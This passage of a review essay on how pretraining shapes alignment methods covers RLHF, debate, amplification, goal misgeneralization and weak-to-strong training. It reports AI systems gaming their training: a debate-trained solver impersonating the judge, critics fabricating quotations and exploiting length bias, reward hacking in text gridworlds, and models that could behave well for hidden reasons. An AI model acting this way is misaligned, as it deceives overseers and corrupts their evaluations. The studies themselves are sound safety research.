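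The method later worked more broadly than these results suggested. Each agent learned a single robot task or game, so it could not have generalized across tasks as InstructGPT did with code and other languages.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also found that agents did poorly when all the comparisons came from the start of training, a finding that has held up well. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. The early clips showed bad play, so the reward model learned only part of what mattered later.

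Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared the two approaches on Gemma, a pretrained Google model with 9 billion parameters. Their online method collected comparisons in small batches and updated both the reward model and the policy after each one. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons that all came from the starting model. Some of this gain came from other improvements to the algorithm, and the judge was a reward model built on a larger language model, not a person. (A predicted thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation.)

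One of those improvements was to choose answers for comparison by how uncertain the reward model was about them. Christiano and colleagues had tried a cruder version, picking the clips for which three reward models' predictions differed most, and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. That early result was too pessimistic, though the later work changed the selection method as well as starting from a pretrained model.

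Collecting labels in advance also seems to do less harm to a pretrained model than to one trained from scratch. InstructGPT was trained mostly on labels collected this way, and it still improved. A pretrained policy already writes roughly the kind of answer that labelers will compare, and the KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. An Atari agent trained from scratch, however, soon reaches situations that its early random play never produced as it improves.

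### Debate over handwritten digits

Comparisons only work if people can tell which behaviour is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a judge over questions too hard to judge directly. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

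"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image network that received only four or six pixels of each digit. Two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

In one version of the debate, the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. If the image showed a 5, for example, the liar might claim it was an 8. With six pixels, each debater revealed three, the judge's network scored both digits, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image, and the honest debater had to beat every one. In another version, the liar did not have to commit and won whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

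| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar does not commit | Debate, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The commitment rule accounts for much of the improvement. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy by 37 points when the liar had to commit and by 11.5 points otherwise.

The debaters learned nothing and chose pixels by tree search, which tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge's network. Their starting behaviour therefore didn't matter, since a search can find a good move that an untrained debater would almost never make. The judge started from random weights but had learned the features the task required by training on correctly labelled images of digits. The game didn't involve human norms or instructions, because the debaters' only statements were pixels, which can mislead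 the judge but can't be false. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the results promising but asked whether truth would keep its advantage where statements are harder to check.

Debate has had mixed results with language models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and report that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, which is close to the MNIST setup, but helped less consistently without that advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate between models with no debate training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

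Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters, using a pretrained model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for both roles. One role wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and the other criticized them, while a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. In a comparison run without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

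The two-point gain is in the solver's accuracy, whereas the MNIST results measure the judge's accuracy, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. The solver's accuracy also stayed up as training continued, which is more useful than the gain because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

This success depended on keeping the critiques short. Without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic often fabricated quotations from the solution. Debaters who can only reveal pixels cannot write at length or fabricate quotations. The MNIST experiment had a milder version of the problem, since the liar's successes clustered on 8s and 9s. Debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space that rules out an 8.

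Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but after training both groups nitpicked in the same adversarial way. A pretrained critic can understand a request to be fair, but here the reward for winning overrode it.

Unlike the MNIST judge, human and pretrained judges also have opinions before the debate starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not help.

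Debate helped weaker language models less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The MNIST experiment therefore overstated how reliably debate helps a weak judge, and because it used only one kind of judge, it could not show how much the benefit varies between judges.

### Amplification on algorithmic tasks

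In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, another way to supervise work that people can't judge directly. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer in one step, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

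One of their five test tasks involved a permutation $\sigma$ of up to 64 items, which works like a fixed way of shuffling cards. The question was where item $x$ ends up after a given number of shuffles. The rule for breaking it down was

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)),\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

To find the result of 12 shuffles, the system works out where $x$ is after six and then where that position leads after six more. At first, the network has random weights and can't help. But a question about two or three shuffles needs only the results of single shuffles, which the expert could look up directly. The network learned these answers, then used them for four to seven shuffles, and after five such stages it could handle up to 63. Errors could build up, because if a question depends on two easier ones and the network gets each right 98% of the time,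 independently, the combined answer is right only about 96% of the time.

A short program stood in for the human expert, and a second network learned to imitate how the program decomposed questions. As a result, training needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. But amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

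The network began with no useful features, and its questions used a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols, so it had no human norms or instructions to understand. Poor starting behaviour did not matter much because the network copied the team's answers and did not have to find good ones by trial and error. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei noted that the experiment could not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks. They expected real tasks to need far more examples and thought that imitating the expert might require a high-quality language model.

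Researchers now have such models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) traces the idea through recursive summarization, in which a model summarizes parts of a long text and then summarizes the summaries. In *D-CORE* (2026), which is closer to the original training loop, a pretrained reasoning model splits a problem that requires software tools into subtasks, solves them, and then trains on the combined reasoning. A few examples in the prompt help it produce the subtasks, whereas the 2018 network had to learn decomposition from thousands of calls. In this respect, the toy experiment understated what a pretrained learner could do.

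However, D-CORE also gives the model reference solutions, which it reports matter most for getting good decompositions. Amplification was meant for problems where nobody has a reference solution, so D-CORE doesn't test it on those problems. The toy tasks also made decomposition look easier than it often is, because each came with an exact rule. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks and proposes training a model to do it instead. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) looks for a form of supervision that works when a task doesn't split easily.

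A similar loop has gone much further from a random start in the board game Go. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how AlphaGo Zero alternated between searching for better moves and training its network to find them without the search. After 36 hours, the program using search was stronger than the version that had beaten world champion Lee Sedol. The essay presents this as a plausible way to train language models. But AlphaGo Zero's training relied on the rules of Go to determine who won, and there are no such rules for judging medical advice.

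### The agent that went right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

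To find out what the agents were pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. The part of the network that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the network learned whichever was easier. Going right is useful throughout a level, while the coin matters only at the end. The network also started without any features for recognizing coins, and it never had to distinguish the coin from the end wall because the two were always next to each other.

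Knowledge of human norms might have made the agent more likely to pursue the coin. People who have played video games expect to collect coins, but to a network with random weights, a coin means no more than any other patch of pixels. The agent took only images as input, so nobody could tell it the goal in words. It began by playing at random, with no habit of collecting things.

When the researchers placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to get the coin after further training without reward on the new levels.

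A pretrained model's existing associations can also point to the wrong goal. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key even when there were twice as many keys as chests. Arghal, Chen and colleagues found a weaker version of this in GPT-OSS-20B, a pretrained language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They described a small grid in text and asked the model to reach a goal square.

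When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key.

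Arghal and colleagues did no training on these grids, so the model's attraction to keys probably came from what it had already learned about them. The prompt may have contributed, because it explained what keys and doors were. The toy games predicted the kind of mistake well, but their agents learned to make it from the training levels, whereas the language model already had the tendency.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small reinforcement learning tasks, as text for language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two rewards. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering safer ones. Prompts that encouraged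 exploration did not fix this. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct but the training levels were ambiguous. Both results suggest that a capable starting policy isn't enough if the training signal doesn't distinguish the intended behaviour from an easier one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the CoinRun result that also applies to honesty. Even when every label is correct, a model might learn to give either the correct answer or the answer its human supervisor would give. In CoinRun, the remedy was to add levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end. For honesty, the equivalent would be to add correctly labeled questions that the supervisor would get wrong, but these are hard to get when the supervisor writes the labels.

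## The same method with and without pretraining

Early alignment experiments differ from later work on language models in task, network size and training method as well as in starting weights. In a few studies, researchers came closer to changing only the starting weights while keeping the method fixed. Most of the networks in these studies output a label or a score rather than text, so the results are mainly about which features a network has available.

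### Choosing which examples to label

Suppose a classifier's training images show only red squares and blue circles. The labels fit a rule about colour and a rule about shape equally well, and a label for a blue square would settle which rule the user wants. Active learning uses the model's predictions to choose which unlabelled examples a person should label next. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether pretraining helps active learning find examples like the blue square.

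They first fine-tuned a network on a small labelled set. The network then predicted labels for a large unlabelled pool, and an acquisition rule scored each example $x$ by

$$a(x;\mathcal M)=-\max_i p(y_i\mid x;\mathcal M),$$

where $p(y_i\mid x;\mathcal M)$ is the probability that the model $\mathcal M$ gives to label $y_i$. The rule, called least confidence, requests labels for the examples with the highest scores, which are those whose likeliest label has a low probability. An image with predicted probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores −0.55, so it goes ahead of one with 0.95 and 0.05, which scores −0.95. After each batch of new labels, Tamkin and colleagues retrained the original network on the larger set and repeated the cycle.

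The main test was Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matches its background in 95% of the training images, so a network can do well in training by using only the background. They match in half of the evaluation images. The pretrained network, BiT, had been trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs. The control had the same architecture but started from random weights.

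When the pretrained network chose its training examples by least confidence, its accuracy was 11 points higher than with randomly chosen examples, and it matched the final accuracy of random choice with a fifth as many labels. Both networks in this comparison were pretrained, so the fivefold reduction measures the benefit of choosing which examples to label, not the whole benefit of pretraining. The networks that started from random weights did no better when they chose their examples, and sometimes did worse, even after Tamkin and colleagues tried a range of training settings.

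The pretrained models gained less on the other datasets:

| Dataset and task | Accuracy gain over random choice | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or waterbird | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam: species in wildlife camera photographs | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson: whether a photograph contains a person | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon: star rating of a product review | 1 point | 1.3 times |

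The Amazon result came from RoBERTa, a pretrained text model. The controls trained from random initialization were all image networks, so the comparison between pretrained and random initialization is untested for text.

Most of the Waterbirds gain came from images in which the bird and background don't match, where accuracy rose by 25 points on average. Least confidence picked these images far more often than random choice would. To see why, suppose a classifier has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each equal to +1 or −1, and gives both a weight of 2. When the features match, the classifier is 98% confident. When they don't, they cancel out and it is 50% confident, so least confidence picks the mismatched images first. A network without these features may also be unsure about many images, but for reasons unrelated to birds or backgrounds.

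Tamkin and colleagues checked for such features with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test whether a property can be read from them. Their probe sorted images into the four combinations of bird and background, which were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Before any fine-tuning, the probe averaged 40% accuracy on the pretrained network and 31% on the one with random weights. The gap was largest for waterbirds on land, where accuracy was 63% on the pretrained network and 19% on the other.

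These numbers are only weak evidence that the network represents birds and backgrounds cleanly, because the probe is wrong 60% of the time. The cases where active learning worked and failed support the explanation better. On iWildCam, it beat random choice with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but not with one pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. Increasing the depth from 50 layers to 101 made no visible difference, so the amount of pretraining data seems to have mattered more than the size of the network. In preliminary tests on tumour tissue and satellite photographs, which look little like ImageNet, active learning did no better than random choice even with a pretrained network.

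Another possible cause is better calibration. A network is well calibrated if, for example, its predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and pretraining tends to improve this. Calibration matters here because the acquisition rule depends directly on the network's confidence. These experiments don't separate the effects of better calibration from those of better features.

Pretrained features can also make data selection worse, depending on how they are used. Xie, Tomizuka and Zhan (2021), in *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning*, chose training images for an object detector by spreading their choices as widely as possible across a pretrained network's feature space. The detector did worse than with randomly chosen images, especially when the labelling budget was small. Each image was represented by a single vector, which probably missed small objects, and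 the selection rule seemed to favour simple scenes. When they instead took features from separate regions of each image, using the same pretrained network, they outperformed most earlier active learning methods.

For a model that gives medical advice, a good acquisition rule would ask people to compare a short honest answer with a long false one, but they would still have to say which was better. In Waterbirds, the pretrained network was much less accurate on mismatched images when the labels were chosen at random, so it did not settle on the intended rule by itself. Pretraining made the ambiguity easier to find, and people's labels resolved it. The result is therefore evidence that pretraining makes features available, but not that it builds in a preference for what the user meant.

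### A reward model that reads an agent's features

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Jelley, Cao and colleagues applied the RLHF pipeline to an agent in *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat video game. They pretrained a 103-million-parameter network on 9,875 hours of recorded games to imitate human players by predicting their controller actions. The task was to run from a starting point to one of three jump pads, which takes a good player about ten seconds. The pretrained agent reached a pad in 56% of episodes, while an agent taking random actions never did.

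Jelley and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad. Its failure rate fell to about 10%. A network of the same size, trained from scratch on the same 300 runs, failed about 20% of the time, even though it received 20,000 updates and the pretrained agent only 1,500.

The two agents also made different mistakes. When an agent trained from scratch missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind the pad. The pretrained agent sometimes turned around and tried again, which none of the 300 runs had shown. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the pretrained agent kept some behaviour from the wider set of recordings. If so, the difference comes from the agent's starting behaviour as much as from its features.

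The reward-model experiment better isolates the effect of features. A simulated judge ranked runs that reached the chosen pad first, then runs that reached another pad, then failures, and preferred shorter runs within each group. Jelley and colleagues trained the same kind of small network on either the fine-tuned agent's frozen activations or a random projection of each frame (512 fixed, randomly weighted sums of its pixel values).

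The agent's activations gave better reward models at every dataset size. With about 100 comparisons, these models were over 90% accurate on pairs of new runs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour.

The labels contain even less information than their number suggests, because the judge compared every pair of runs in the training set. Fifteen runs yield 105 pairs, but a complete ranking of 15 runs carries at most about 40 bits of information. However, this judge was perfectly consistent, unlike people.

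The random projection is a poor stand-in for a network without pretraining. The agent's network has convolutional and attention layers, and its activations can draw on the previous three seconds of play. The projection has no such layers and handles one frame at a time, so some of the measured advantage could come from the architecture rather than pretraining. A closer control would freeze a randomly initialized copy of the agent's network and read its activations in the same way.

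For the right-hand pad, the accuracy of the reward model with random projections fell to about 20% as it received more comparisons, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the successful runs to that pad, 84% started from the same point. Jelley and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to prefer short runs from that point. When the reward model used the agent's activations instead of random projections, its accuracy rose to about 100% on the same task.

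If this explanation is right, the available features affected which rule the reward model learned as well as how many labels it needed. When a network can't easily compute the intended property, a shortcut may be the best rule it can find. It is therefore harder in practice than in principle to separate the effect of features from a bias toward one reading over another. But the explanation is incomplete, because a shortcut that worked on the training runs should not do so much worse than chance on new runs by the same agent.

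Jelley and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to steer agents towards one pad. The pretrained agent learned to go left faster than the agent trained from scratch, but learned to go right more slowly. These results varied a lot between runs.

The cause seems to be how the pretrained agent behaved after fine-tuning. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right-hand pad began at the right-hand starting points, where half of all episodes begin. Reinforcement learning therefore had few successful runs to reward from those points, and after about a day of training the agent reached the right-hand pad only around 40% of the time. Better reward features could not have fixed this, because the best reward models were already almost perfectly accurate for both pads. After an extra round of imitation on the 20% of runs that the reward model scored highest, the agent succeeded often enough for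 reinforcement learning to work.

### Weak-to-strong training throughout pretraining

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, let researchers compare different amounts of training without changing the model's architecture or size. Yao and colleagues ran weak-to-strong training, in which a strong student learns from a weaker teacher's labels, on 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The teachers were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families.

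Each teacher labelled 4,000 examples from a dataset about either helpfulness or harmlessness. The student learned from these labels in a single pass, and Yao and colleagues measured its accuracy on another 4,000 examples. They kept the checkpoint frozen and read its activations with a linear head.

At the earliest checkpoints, the students did worse than their teachers. They improved as pretraining continued, overtook the teachers and then levelled off with some fluctuation. With Pythia, the students did worse for roughly the first 15 checkpoints. These cover only about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps (3%), because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start. The first checkpoint is the untrained network, so the study also compares pretraining with a random start.

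To test whether features explained the improvement, Yao and colleagues also fitted linear probes to each checkpoint's final layer, using true labels. They compared probe accuracy with the student's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other accounts for.

| Model and dataset | $R^2$ with probe accuracy | $R^2$ with evaluation loss |
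|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy predicts weak-to-strong success better than the ordinary measure of pretraining progress does. It was the better predictor in three of the four cases and tied in the fourth.

The match between probe and student is also partly built into the design. Both are linear classifiers on frozen activations, and the main difference is that the student learns from the teacher's labels instead of the true ones. If no linear classifier can detect the concept in a checkpoint's activations, the student can't succeed whatever labels it gets.

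The figure of 0.90 also depends heavily on the difference between very early checkpoints and later ones. It corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.95, but the correlation between the checkpoints' ranks was only 0.76. For OLMo on harmlessness, the rank correlation was 0.39. Probe accuracy separates checkpoints that fail badly from those that work, but is less useful for ranking the ones that work.

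Freezing the checkpoint limits what we can conclude from the failures, because an untrained network with a linear head cannot learn features from the labels. Updating all its weights might work better, although 4,000 labels are very few for learning to read English. The early students were also "strong" only in the sense of being larger. All of them had the same fixed teacher, and a barely trained network with 7 billion parameters has learned less about language than a well-trained one with 1 billion.

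This also helps reconcile the results with the theorems that need no pretraining. An untrained Pythia with a trainable linear head is a kind of random-feature network, like those Medvedev and colleagues studied. But Pythia's few thousand random features almost certainly can't express which of two replies is more helpful, and its teacher had learned features, so the theorem's conditions don't hold.

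Yao and colleagues similarly argue that pretraining is what makes weak-to-strong generalization reliable in large language models, though they accept that it is possible without pretraining under particular assumptions. Their experiments support this claim for helpfulness and harmlessness. They did not test harder skills such as mathematical reasoning or code, which are closer to the cases where people would need to supervise a model more capable than themselves.

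### Reward heads on frozen models

If pretraining supplies the features that a reward model needs, training only the last layer should work fairly well. The standard reward model that Lambert describes has a small linear head as its last layer. Developers usually train the rest of the network as well, but some recent work leaves it frozen.

*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) proposes training small reward models on a language model's stored activations. The language model already produces these when it writes an answer, so the reward model adds little computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the language-model part of the reward model and updates only the head while the policy trains. It argues that pretraining on large bodies of text has already produced general representations, whereas the head depends entirely on preference data. It also cites findings that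 retraining only the last layer on a small dataset can make a network much more robust. If so, the frozen layers already contained better features, but the old last layer gave too much weight to the wrong ones.

An earlier approach, preference-model pretraining, dates from 2021 and adds a training stage instead of freezing anything. Between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons, the model is trained on a large set of existing comparisons, such as votes on answers in online forums, so that it should need fewer new ones from people. In the same line of experiments, models that learned to rank answers did much better than models that learned to imitate good ones. The extra stage makes sense only if learning to predict text doesn't teach a reward model everything it needs.

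In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well frozen features work without human preference labels. They used Qwen3-VL, a family of pretrained models that take images and text. Each training pair was a caption from the web and a copy with an error in it, such as "two brown horses beside a red fence" changed to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". A head on top of the frozen features learned to score the original higher. For the smallest model, this required fitting only 2,048 weights.

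When only a linear head is trained, with a fixed quadratic penalty on its weights, its random initialization doesn't matter. Li and colleagues show that this problem has a single best solution, which gradient descent reaches from any start. What the head learns depends on the frozen features, the comparisons and, to some extent, the optimizer they used in practice. Across 540 combinations of training settings, the benchmark score varied by only 0.03 percentage points.

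The head on the largest model (32 billion parameters) scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging answers about images, and roughly matched it on two other benchmarks. This is a strong result for a linear function of frozen activations, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and isn't one of the best current judges.

Using an intermediate layer instead of the last one gained 5.8 points on the 4-billion-parameter model, and the best layer was 4 to 12 layers below the top, depending on the model. A probe of the last layer can therefore understate how much information is available in a pretrained network. This could also affect the checkpoint study, since Yao and colleagues mainly report probes of the last layer.

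A linear head on frozen features did not always extract everything the task needed. When Li and colleagues used 15,000 pairs from a curated preference dataset instead of edited captions, training the whole network raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61%, though the pretrained start probably still helped. Some of the model's ability was also easier to reach through language than through a linear reading of one layer. On one benchmark, the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.6% when asked to judge the answers in words and 59.9% with the linear head.

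The same features also supported different rewards. Li and colleagues trained two heads on separate sets of caption edits, one with changes that another vision model could detect and one with changes it couldn't. The heads had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in how well they judged hallucinations, meaning claims that the image doesn't support. In another test, a head trained with rejected captions taken from different images reached 99% accuracy in training but scored below the untrained baseline on the benchmark, because it had learned to use length and style. Good features made both the intended reward and a shortcut easy to learn, and the comparisons determined which one the head learned.

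### What a random start cannot rule out

Features learned in pretraining probably explain much of the gap for networks that classify or score, because the advantage depends on how much relevant data the network has seen, and a linear head with a few thousand weights can produce a useful reward model. Nobody has shown that features explain the whole gap, and for agents they clearly don't. The pretrained game agent had nearly perfect reward models for both pads but still learned one task much more slowly than the other.

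A random-start control removes all of pretraining's contributions at once. In Waterbirds, the network can't follow instructions and can always output either label, so neither understanding of instructions nor starting behaviour can explain the difference pretraining makes. Better features, better calibration and weights that are easier to train all remain possible explanations. Tamkin and colleagues tried many training settings, which makes the last explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

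A more informative control for the bird task would be a network pretrained for just as long on irrelevant data, such as images of tissue samples. If it needed as many bird labels as a randomly initialized network, the ordinary network's advantage would come from features suited to photographs. If it did almost as well as the ordinary network, the advantage would come from something more general, such as weights that respond well to further training.

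Probe results leave a similar gap, because a probe can find information in a network that later training never uses. A direct test would remove that information from the activations, for instance by deleting the direction the probe found, and then repeat the training. If pretraining no longer reduced the number of labels needed, the information was responsible for the reduction. None of the studies here ran this test.

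The effect of prior knowledge of human norms is even harder to isolate with a randomly initialized network. If such a network learns to favor longer answers over honest ones, it may have had no feature for honesty, or it may have had nothing that made honesty the more likely interpretation of the labels. Separating these explanations requires comparing two pretrained networks that can both represent honesty but were trained on text in which people treat it differently.

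## Changing the text a model is pretrained on

Several studies avoid the limits of a random-start control by comparing networks that have all had some pretraining. The researchers vary the amount or content of the pretraining text, then apply the same later training to every network.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pretraining text. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, with three versions each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public RoBERTa model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned all 13 models to sort sentences into two classes, using training labels that fit two different rules.

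One of the 20 tasks pairs a grammatical rule (the main verb is in the "-ing" form) with a surface rule (the sentence contains "the"). A simplified version looks like this:

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, class 1 | The cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | Yes |
| Training, class 0 | Cats who are eating mice purr | No | No |
| Test | Cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | No |
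| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr | No | Yes |

Both rules get every training sentence right, but they disagree on every test sentence. The linguistic bias score measures which rule the model learned. It is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers on the test sentences and the answers the grammatical rule gives:

$$\text{LBS}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

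$TP$ and $TN$ count the sentences the model correctly puts in class 1 and class 0, and $FP$ and $FN$ count those it wrongly puts there. A score of 1 means the model always follows grammar, −1 means it always follows the surface rule, and 0 means it favours neither. If a test has 50 sentences of each class and the model follows grammar on 40 of each, the score is (1,600 − 100)/2,500, or 0.6.

A low score means little if the model can't detect the grammatical feature. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned each model on tasks where only one rule fitted, and dropped it from any comparison involving a feature it had failed to learn. Most models passed, including those pretrained on 1 million words, but two of the four grammatical features, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective, took about 100 million words to learn.

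Models needed far more text to prefer the grammatical rule. When the training data was fully ambiguous, every model pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly chose the surface rule. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words often chose the grammatical rule, and it still frequently chose the surface rule.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training data with sentences that could be classified correctly only by the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when this share was between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched.

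Available features explain why a model can learn the grammatical rule, but not why it picks that rule when a simpler one fits just as well. The second mechanism, knowledge of human norms, predicts this kind of choice for honesty and length. The choice also depends on the shortcut. Most of the models preferred grammar to sentence length without any help, but they strongly preferred capitalization to grammar.

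Two things weaken the conclusion about quantity. The 30-billion-word model also trained on a wider mix of sources than the others, so more text may not be the only cause. A model can pass the single-rule test while its grammatical feature remains harder to use than the word "the", so the change in preference might partly come from the feature becoming easier to use.

### Understanding human values without adopting them

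A model that can tell honest advice from flattery might still flatter. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, made a general version of this objection in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He argued that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would probably understand what people want, but that understanding a goal doesn't make a system pursue it. Developers would therefore have to give the system the right goal before it is intelligent enough to understand what they want, because a system with the wrong goal would have no reason to replace it after coming to understand them.

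The best reply is that pretrained language models acquire these abilities in a different order. They learn a great deal about what people value before alignment training begins, so alignment training can build on concepts they already have. Understanding these values doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt them, but it may greatly reduce the evidence needed for it to do so. The hope in *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* that noisy feedback may be enough relies on the same reasoning.

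One task in the RoBERTa experiments set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalization. The model pretrained on 30 billion words needed about 10 clarifying sentences in 10,000 to follow grammar reliably, while models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed about 100.

But this reply only works if the training data distinguishes the intended goal from competing goals. It also barely addresses the case of a model that understands its training well enough to behave as developers want for reasons other than having that goal.

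### Marking good and bad text during pretraining

Research on the content of pretraining started with simpler targets than honesty. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, aiming to make them avoid offensive text, personal information or badly formatted code. Their most successful method, conditional training, used an automatic scorer to put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code. The model learned to predict text that fitted the marker, and users then started every request with the "good" marker.

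This let the model learn from offensive text without producing much of it. The average toxicity score of its output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little loss of ability on language tasks. Filtering out bad documents also worked well but reduced the model's ability more on two of the three tasks.

To compare this with fine-tuning, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and used feedback only for the remaining tokens. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with feedback throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half, and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. The model with feedback throughout also held up better against prompts designed to extract such information, taking ten rounds of attack to reach the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

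Starting earlier also meant using more feedback, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. The "human preferences" came from automatic classifiers and a code-style checker, and none of the three tasks required the model to weigh competing values.

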